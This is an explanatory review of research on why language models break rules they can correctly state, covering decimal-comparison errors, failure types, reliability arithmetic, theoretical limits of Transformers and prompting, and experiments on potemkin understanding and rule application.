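# Can better prompts make language models apply the rules they can state?

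## The gap between stating a rule and applying it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often explain a rule correctly and then give an answer that breaks it. A well-known example is comparing two decimals. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked two models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is larger. When asked how to compare decimals in general, both correctly described the school method of writing one number above the other, lining up the decimal points, and comparing digit by digit from the left. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same two numbers as its worked example, and this time concluded that 9.90 is larger.

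The wrong answers came with different explanations. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which is true but means that 9.9 is larger. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, which is what a pupil gets by borrowing from the units column and forgetting to reduce it by one. The correct difference is −0.79. GPT-4o's explanation was based on software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

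A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and data. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. A model's stated rule is the one it gives when asked how to do a task, and its applied rule is the one its answers conform to. Zhang counts a model as comprehending a procedure if the model can explain it, and "knowing" a rule need not mean more than that.

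Zhang attributes the gap to the models' architecture and training, but studied them without explicit reasoning aids or tool use, in which a model hands part of a task to an external program such as a calculator. The example was also a year old by then. It went viral in July 2024, when The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral AI among those that picked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Newer models do better. In Opper AI's small poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were each asked once and answered correctly. Small models still had trouble with related questions in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026). When the two numbers were written in different notations, the best of several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 70% of comparisons right and the worst did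 no better than chance, while GPT-4.1 got over 92%.

### Three kinds of failure

A model may break a rule because it doesn't know the rule (a knowledge failure), because it knows the rule but doesn't recognize that the case falls under it (a recognition failure), or because it applies the right rule incorrectly (an execution failure). Execution here means carrying out a procedure that the model already knows or that the prompt supplies.

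Zhang's two models may not have failed in the same way. If GPT-4o's explanation reflects what went wrong, it applied a sound rule for version numbers to a question about decimals, which is a recognition failure. Claude Sonnet 4 lined up the right digits and then drew the wrong conclusion, which looks like an execution failure. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its steps and reasoned that .11 exceeds .8 because 11 exceeds 8. Without asking it to explain decimals, one cannot tell whether it lacked the proper rule or failed to use it.

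To test whether errors come from missing knowledge, *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the knowledge and checked whether the errors went away. Eight models answered 287 multiple-choice questions derived from Korean exams and other tests, first from memory, then with three relevant facts in the prompt, then with further statements on how the facts relate (such as which is the principle and which the exception). The facts removed most errors on questions where the model had to judge whether a case met the condition of a single rule, and seven of the eight models reached between 83% and 100%. When two or more rules conflicted, accuracy stayed between 63% and 94% even with the facts, and the further statements added 3 to 15 points. The pattern means more than the accuracy levels, because the study excluded questions that a small model, GPT-5-nano, could answer.

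The categories in *KLEAR* do not exactly match the three above. *KLEAR* counts it as a knowledge failure when a model never mentions the required rule, even if the model could have recited it on request.

Recognition failures need a different test, because a model can answer correctly without recognising that the rule applies. In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if a car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such errors to a failure to activate knowledge the models already have, in this case that a car must be present to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may also answer "drive" merely because it has learned to treat driving as the safe reply.

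The test uses 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden constraint, for instance by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. A model's score is the rate at which it chose the cautious option when the constraint applied, minus the rate at which it did so when the constraint was removed. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the constraint applied, but also in 18% of trials without it, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 chose that option in 92% of trials with the constraint and 31% without it, for a score of 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios went into the test.

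Execution failures are easiest to see where the rules are mechanical. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) covers tasks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact grammar. One contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. This rule is simple, but models failed to keep the two counts equal when the strings grew long. A language model that graded the failed answers gave notably lower marks for applying the rules step by step than for understanding the task.

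Something similar happens in longer tasks. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs. In one task about a game, the agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule that a magical ward protects only once. It still treated the ward as active after it had been used up, and the mistake carried into every later step.

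A run can have more than one kind of failure, so removing one may only uncover another. When Yuan and colleagues sorted the failed runs of the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, 54.9% had failed because the model chose the wrong set of rules despite having the relevant evidence. Giving the model the right rules raised its score only from 55.3 to 60.4 out of 100. The score multiplies correctness by a grade for the reasoning, so it is not a plain percentage. A likely explanation for the small gain is that the runs were sorted by their earliest decisive error, and a run given the right rules can still fail at applying them.

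### Average accuracy and reliability

Most of the figures so far are averages, which can hide how dependable a model is. A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. If a model is right 95% of the time on a certain question, its chance of being right in all of 25 independent trials is 0.95^25, or about 28%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 25 right, it would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. The same calculation applies to a single task of 25 steps in which any error spoils the result, provided the errors are independent. Success on such a task depends on per-step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out one step correctly.

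Two models can both average 95% accuracy and behave quite differently. Suppose model A has a 95% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, while model B always gets 95 of them right and the other five wrong. If each question were asked 25 times, A would answer about 28 of the questions correctly every time, and B would do so for 95. Users of B can learn which five questions to avoid, but users of A can't because its errors can occur on any question.

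Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. Model A would score 0.81 and model B would score 1, because the score is higher when results are more consistent, whether the answers are right or wrong. They tested 15 models on this measure, along with measures of robustness and of how well a model's confidence predicts its success, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

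Repeating one prompt can miss failures that appear only when the prompt changes. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) identify a class of failures in which a model does well until the task changes slightly. The decimal question may belong to this class. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly every time in its official chat format. The paper starts from the hypothesis that the format causes the failure, which can be tested only by changing the format.

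Passing a single trial is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. If each of the four models in Opper AI's poll were right only 90% of the time, there would still be about a 66% chance that all four would pass.

### History: prompting as a remedy

In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do a new task without further training if the prompt included a few solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit GPT's success with making it common to use one general model for many tasks and change only the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022. Examples with written-out reasoning, or just a request to think step by step, improved answers to simple logic and maths problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. After these two successes, it was natural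 to suspect the prompt whenever a model failed. The chain-of-thought gains came from models that had to be prompted to write out the steps. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to do this unprompted, so the early results are a poor guide to what the same request does for a current model.

### Three meanings of an ideal prompt

Zhang holds that models remain brittle "even under idealized prompting", but whether this is true depends on what makes a prompt ideal.

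One answer is to write a complete prompt, which spells out the whole procedure unambiguously and leaves the model nothing to discover. Experiments test this by giving models the rules and counting the errors that remain. Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues did this only in part, because their models still had to work out how the supplied rules applied to the case. If a prompt also specifies how the rules apply and the model still makes errors, the model is failing to carry out the procedure.

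The ideal prompt can also be defined by performance, as the best one that a search has found. Prompt optimization automates the search by trying many prompts and keeping whichever scores best on a set of test examples. That prompt may be incomplete or make no sense to a human reader. The evidence for it is its score, which should be measured on fresh examples because a prompt can work well on one test and few others. Handwritten prompts can have the same problem. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt structure called STAR got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on one set of questions about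 hidden constraints but did not improve its score on the paired scenarios.

Finally, one can mean the best prompt that could exist, even if no one ever finds it. For a given model and task, this is the prompt *π* with the highest *A*(*π*), the share of the task's inputs that the model answers correctly after *π*. The prompt has to be the same for every input, because otherwise it could simply contain the answer. Complete prompts and searched prompts are among the possible prompts, so their scores are lower bounds on the best possible score. Experiments can therefore show that a good prompt exists, but failing to find one does not show that none does.

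Establishing a limit on what prompts can achieve requires a proof about what the model can compute. The best-known result on prompts instead shows how much they can achieve. Qiu and colleagues proved that a single Transformer (the network design behind most language models) can compute any computable function correctly on every input, given a suitable prompt for that function and as long as it may write a chain of thought. They constructed this Transformer for the purpose, and the proof does not establish that a model trained on ordinary text has such prompts.

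## Theory: what a prompt can make a language model compute

If no Transformer of a certain kind can do a task, then no trained model of that kind can do it, whatever the prompt. A proof that some Transformer can do the task is weaker evidence about real models, because training may never produce the weights (the numbers inside the network) that the proof requires.

### A single pass through the network

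A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to compute a weighted average of information from other positions for every position in the text. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A layer handles all positions at the same time, but it needs the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work to produce a token, and a longer prompt increases the work in each round without adding rounds.

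This is a problem for tasks with many steps that depend on one another, such as working out the order of five cups after a long series of shuffles. If the model has to give the answer as its first token, it gets the same number of rounds however many shuffles there are.

Computer scientists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for longer inputs and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT can take any number of inputs.

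Transformers that answer without a chain of thought can only solve problems in TC0, according to earlier work described in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). That result lets numerical precision grow slowly with input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for constant precision, which is closer to how real models run. Those Transformers can only solve problems in AC0, which is TC0 without MAJORITY gates. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results without a chain of thought still fall inside TC0.

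Researchers believe that the cup problem lies outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. The same is true of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

No prompt can raise the limit on what a model can compute in an immediate answer, because a prompt only adds input to the same layers. But many simple tasks are well within that limit. For example, a shallow circuit can compare two decimals by checking all the digits at once and picking out the leftmost difference. So a shortage of sequential steps doesn't explain the errors in comparing 9.9 and 9.11.

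### What written steps add

A chain of thought avoids the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The model can write down the order of the cups after one shuffle and then apply the next shuffle to that order.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps. For an input of length *n*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log *n* steps add little to what a Transformer can compute, and that it still cannot solve the route problem under standard conjectures. If the number of steps is proportional to *n*, a Transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state. The cups are an example, and their 120 possible orders are the states. About *n*² steps are enough to solve the route problem. If the number of steps may be any fixed power of *n*, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which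 are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by such a power.

The positive results use a construction in which each token the model writes stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction needs an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how layers normalize their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

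Li, Liu and colleagues showed that *T* written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates, even at constant precision. Roughly, the model can write out the value of one gate at a time. They also trained small Transformers on four tasks. A single layer was enough for addition modulo 2, which a network can do in parallel. The other three tasks were combining permutations (as with the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On these, models that answered at once needed many layers or failed, while models that used a chain of thought needed only a few. These models had learned each task from large amounts of synthetic data, so the experiment shows what written steps make possible but doesn't show what a prompt can make a general model do.

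TC0 therefore limits each token a reasoning model writes, not its answer as a whole. Zhang fairly calls written steps "compensatory rather than curative" because they bypass the weakness of a single pass, but they are still useful when they produce the right answer. Zhang also argues that feed-forward networks cannot carry out exact symbolic operations, whatever their weights. Even if this is true of those networks by themselves, it does not extend to a whole Transformer that writes out steps, because the construction by Li, Liu and colleagues simulates circuits exactly.

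### Using one fact to look up another

Zhang also relies on a theorem about function composition from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). Function composition means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people, then the profession of each of *n* possible mothers, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to find John's mother before it can look up her profession.

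Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot do this reliably if *H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*, where *H* is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel), *d* is how many numbers each head outputs, *p* is the number of bits in each number, and the logarithm is base 2.

The proof uses a game with three players. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has John's name and must find the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Since Faye does not know which mother matters, she must send her whole list for Xavier to be sure of the answer. There are *n*^*n* possible lists, so this takes *n* log *n* bits. In an attention layer, the professions can affect the answer only through a weighted sum, which is *d* numbers long, and one total weight for each head. With *H* heads and *p*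 bits per number, that is *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. If this is less than *n* log *n*, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which one Faye has.

The bound applies only to long lists. A layer with 96 heads, *d* = 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on about 198,000 bits (96 × 129 × 16), so the theorem applies when *n* is above roughly 14,000. At 30,000 people, the layer must get at least 18% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. This lower bound on the error rate rises with *n* but never exceeds a third. The argument also doesn't hold for more than one layer, since a second layer can use the mother's name that the first has found.

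A chain of thought solves the simple version of the task by writing down the mother's name. For repeated composition, such as finding the mother of the mother of the mother of John, Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(*n*/(*Hdp*)) chain-of-thought steps. Their closing discussion simplifies this to √*N*, where *N* is the length of the prompt, omitting the model's dimensions. The proof uses a task with √(*n*/(*Hdp*))/100 compositions, so in effect it shows that the chain cannot be much shorter than the number of compositions. This does little to limit a model that writes down one result per step. For the layer in the example above, the number of compositions in the proof would reach 1 only if the list had about 2 billion entries.

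Peng and colleagues also show that, if some unproven but widely accepted conjectures hold, even models with many layers cannot immediately answer large enough cases of several logic problems or of circuit evaluation. Circuit evaluation is the task of computing the output of any circuit that the prompt describes. They think this explains much of why models fail at tasks such as multiplying long numbers. But multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem does not show that models must fail at it. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument about messages to several layers. It treats each layer as one round of communication and shows that a longer sequence of compositions is hard for a model with a given number of layers.

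### What a prompt can and cannot change

Qiu and colleagues constructed a Transformer that can compute any computable function by executing its prompt as a program. The programming language has instructions for a machine with two tapes: move left or right along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, and halt. The Transformer records each operation in its chain of thought, so it can reconstruct the state of the tapes at any point. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of *t* log *t* steps in the chain of thought. The proof assumes that all arithmetic is exact.

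Such a prompt is complete, but it is written in a code specific to this one network, and the proof gives no reason to expect the network to follow instructions in English.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) came close to this with a trained model in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They first showed that 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols are enough to simulate a universal computer. They then found a single system prompt (instructions that come before the user's input) with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model always output its most probable token, so it would treat the same symbols the same way each time, and it only had to read a window of limited length. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, but one example is enough to show that a trained model can have such a prompt. This does not show that the model could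 carry out any procedure a user describes in words.

Other work concerns what a prompt cannot change. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi studied prefix-tuning, which places a sequence of trained vectors before the input at every layer. The possible prefixes include an equivalent for every text prompt, as well as many that correspond to no text. So if no prefix can produce a certain effect, no text placed before the input can either.

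Suppose that one position in a text gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 30% and 15%, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. More generally, if a prefix of one vector takes a share *α*, the output of the attention layer at that position changes from *t* to (1 − *α*)*t* + *αv*, where *v* depends only on the prefix. The prefix adds a vector in a fixed direction to the output, but it cannot change the relative weights of the input words. This limit holds only within one layer. The prefix changes what later layers receive and so can change their attention, though in more limited ways than retraining can.

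Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny Transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order. Retraining its weights to sort in descending order let it get 85% of lists right, but when they trained a prefix instead, it got none right. Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model had learned four tasks and did each about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which one was wanted. A prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

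A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a model that had learned to sort and to add one reached 93% accuracy on sorting a list and then adding one to each number, which it had never seen done. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with how often it occurs in the list. In a similar experiment, adjusting a few of the model's weights gave 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters gave 0%.

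These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of larger language models but still performed badly. If so, fixed attention patterns cannot fully explain why prefixes fail.

These limits are consistent with the proof by Qiu and colleagues. A prefix cannot change relative attention within a layer of their Transformer either, but they built the network with the attention patterns for fetching an instruction and reading a tape, so the prompt only has to supply the program. With a trained model, a prompt can only use the attention patterns that training produced.

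Other existence proofs also depend on special networks. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that prefixes can make a suitable Transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. They add that the required weights are highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. In the lowest dimension their proof covers, the prefix length it guarantees to be enough grows by a factor of about 10^114 each time the permitted error is halved. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) achieves its result with short prompts only by replacing part of the network's first layer with a special function.

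Such proofs reveal little about training, as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows especially clearly. It proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt (one made of vectors instead of text). The layer is untrained, so everything specific to the task must come from the prompt.

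*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) takes training into account by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the mix of tasks in its training data and updates on the text it receives. A prompt then acts as evidence about which task to do. The right prompt is enough for optimal predictions on some tasks, but others require changing the weights.

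A prompt can also carry only a limited amount of information. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^*V* ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, but a one-token prompt can select at most *V* of them. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves a more general version. If a family of tasks is too complex for language to convey, a model cannot tell some of the tasks apart, and no amount of data or scale removes the resulting errors. This limit matters little for stated rules, since a rule that a model can explain in a paragraph fits in a prompt.

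### Finding a good prompt

Anyone who has a program for a task can translate it into a prompt for the Transformer of Qiu and colleagues. Trained models come with no such translation, so their prompts have to be found by search. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how hard this search is in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Their problem is to decide, for a given Transformer and some questions with known answers, whether any text prompt up to a certain length brings the model's error below a certain level. They proved that this is NP-complete, even for a single question. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof constructs Transformers for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. Searching for prompts on real models may be much easier, but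 there is no general guarantee of finding the best one.

Yu and colleagues also proved that a prompt's effect depends on its length relative to the answer's. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's effect fades in the later parts of the answer. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems in some Transformers. The theorems do not give the lengths at which these problems begin for a particular model.

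These limits do not appear in the work of Qiu and colleagues, whose prompts keep working however long the computation gets. Yu and colleagues point out that Qiu's Transformer is a special construction whose attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score. Ordinary attention gives some weight to every token, so a short prompt's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows.

Yu and colleagues also bound how far a prompt's score on the examples used to find it can differ from its score on new ones, for all prompts up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one would need about 945,000 examples to be 95% sure that the difference is at most 10 percentage points for every prompt of up to 100 tokens. Choosing a prompt first and then testing it on fresh examples takes far fewer examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 185 fresh examples are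 enough for the same assurance about that one prompt.

### How errors accumulate

Even a model that has a complete prompt and can do every step of a task may make a mistake. If its per-step accuracy is *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can carry out before its chance of having made no errors falls below a set level. If that level is 50%, then *p*^*n* = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

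In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as an intermediate stop and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *k* disks takes at least 2^*k* − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% |
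| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Short tests can easily fail to show this difference. On 100 single steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy has a 90% chance of a perfect score, but a model with 99% accuracy still has a 37% chance.

The formula requires slightly less than independence. The chance of making no error in *n* steps is always the product of *n* probabilities, each the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. If each of these probabilities is *p*, the product is *p*^*n*, whatever happens after a mistake.

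A model can do worse than the formula predicts. Its accuracy may fall as the text gets longer, for instance because the instructions have less influence. Its errors may also be systematic. If a model always gets one kind of move wrong, and one move in a thousand is of that kind, its average accuracy is 99.9%. The formula then predicts a 36% chance of success on a task of 1,023 moves, but the model will fail every task that includes such a move.

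Models can also do better than the formula predicts, especially when errors are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose that per-step accuracy is 100% in half of all runs and 99.8% in the other half. The average is again 99.9%, but 56% of runs get through 1,023 moves without error. Errors also become concentrated when one mistake leads to others, which Peng and colleagues think is likely once a model has written a wrong token. A few runs then contain most of the errors, so a prediction based on average accuracy underestimates the chance of an error-free run. A model may also notice and correct a mistake, so the final answer can be right even though the formula counts the run as a failure.

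Taking a vote among several attempts can remove a model's random errors, but not an error the model repeats every time.

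## Tests of whether a model applies the rule it states

We need experiments to find out how often a trained model breaks a rule it can state, because we can't work this out from theory. These experiments have to score the model's explanation of the rule separately from its use of the rule.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines for an ABAB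 poem that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about them.

A model fails this test when it defines a concept correctly but answers a question about that concept wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A set of questions is a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. In the experiment, the keystone was the definition. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly and still gets other questions wrong, it has potemkin understanding, and exams written for people are not a valid test of that model.

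The table gives the share of wrong answers after a correct definition. For judging examples, the paper reports twice the error rate so that guessing scores 1, but the table shows the undoubled rate, rounded.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing an example | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
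| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in the table. It did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at judging examples, about the same at writing them and worse at editing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the test to a group of people. They looked at examples of the models' mistakes and concluded that people who understood the concepts would not make them. That is easy to accept for rhymes, but some tasks were harder. One asked for a game whose equilibrium has players choosing actions with specified probabilities, and many students who can define such an equilibrium would struggle to construct one. Another asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists,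 so a person could define the bias perfectly and still get the answer wrong by disagreeing with them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that stating a definition may be too weak a test of understanding. A student who can state the quadratic formula, for example, might not be trusted to understand it until they have used it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter test that also required models to judge several examples correctly. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

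In a second experiment, which needed no human answers, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged its own output in a separate query. Models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low rate, about 5%.

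A third experiment started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them (sometimes with instructions to make a small mistake) and later graded its own answers. About 31% of the grades were unexpected, and o3-mini did no better than average. The paper treats this as a lower bound on potemkins. Each unexpected grade shows that the model made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake could be an arithmetic slip or a failure to write a wrong answer on request, and either could happen without the model misunderstanding the concept.

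### Rules written as programs

Those models date from early 2025 or before. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test of five newer ones: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. It used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule for turning one grid into another. The usual task is to apply the rule to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five others: write the rule as a Python program, tell correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

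The three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, and the other two solved 63% and 73%. The models did all five additional tasks correctly on 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

Part of this drop comes from requiring five successes. If a model has an independent 90% chance of doing each task correctly, it will do all five correctly on only 59% of puzzles. Inconsistency from run to run also matters. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

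The Python programs allow a better comparison, because a program states a rule exactly and can be checked on hundreds of grids. Beger and colleagues found that even when a model had written a correct program for a puzzle, its other answers frequently contradicted that program. This is good evidence that the gap exists in 2026 models. However, most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, and each task began in a new context window, so the model could not see the program it had written.

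The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles, completing all five tasks for 1% to 8% of them. Some of these failures may have happened because the model never found the rule. There is again no human score for comparison. Two or three members of the research team tried the usual version of each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one succeeded.

### A correct calculation followed by the wrong action

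A model may also fail to act on a result it has just worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward with its own average, and the player wants the largest total. The player must choose between pressing the best button found so far and trying another that may be better.

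A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In a common version, the player first tries every button once, then always presses the one with the highest value of *m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *m* is the button's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it and *t* is the total number of presses. The second term is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often.

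Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them, for 50 steps in each of 64 games. They counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button highest, which happened 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases and made the greedy choice, the button with the highest value among those already tried, in 58%.

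The greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button is still untried. The main failure was therefore that the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one. In a separate experiment, the model tried every button at the start, and its results came close to those of UCB. So it could choose well once it had some information about each button.

The study did not test people on the game, and Gemma 2 is a fairly small model from 2024. A similar failure still occurs in engineering problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes problems that have no valid solution, such as a beam loaded beyond what it can bear. One of the older or smaller models noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still gave numbers for a state that could not exist. In both of this paper's main comparisons, the newer model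 rejected more of the impossible problems in all five designs tested.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the ten values in a standard psychological theory, which include security, achievement and benevolence. Ten models and 55 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They also chose among actions that each represented a different value, in dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each person answered about 110 of these dilemma questions, and the analysis included only the 47 people who passed enough attention checks.

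A low correlation between questionnaire scores and choices counts as a gap. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so both showed a gap. Some of the human gap is probably noise, since people who saw the same question twice in a session gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

These correlations are weak evidence of whether a model breaks the rules it states, because someone who values security more than tradition has not committed to any particular advice for a stranger with a job offer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison. It asks a model which values the advice in a scenario should encourage, then examines the advice the model gives in that same scenario.

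A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is more relevant to rules. When asked which action best expressed a named value, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Two experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of the questions. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value of achievement.

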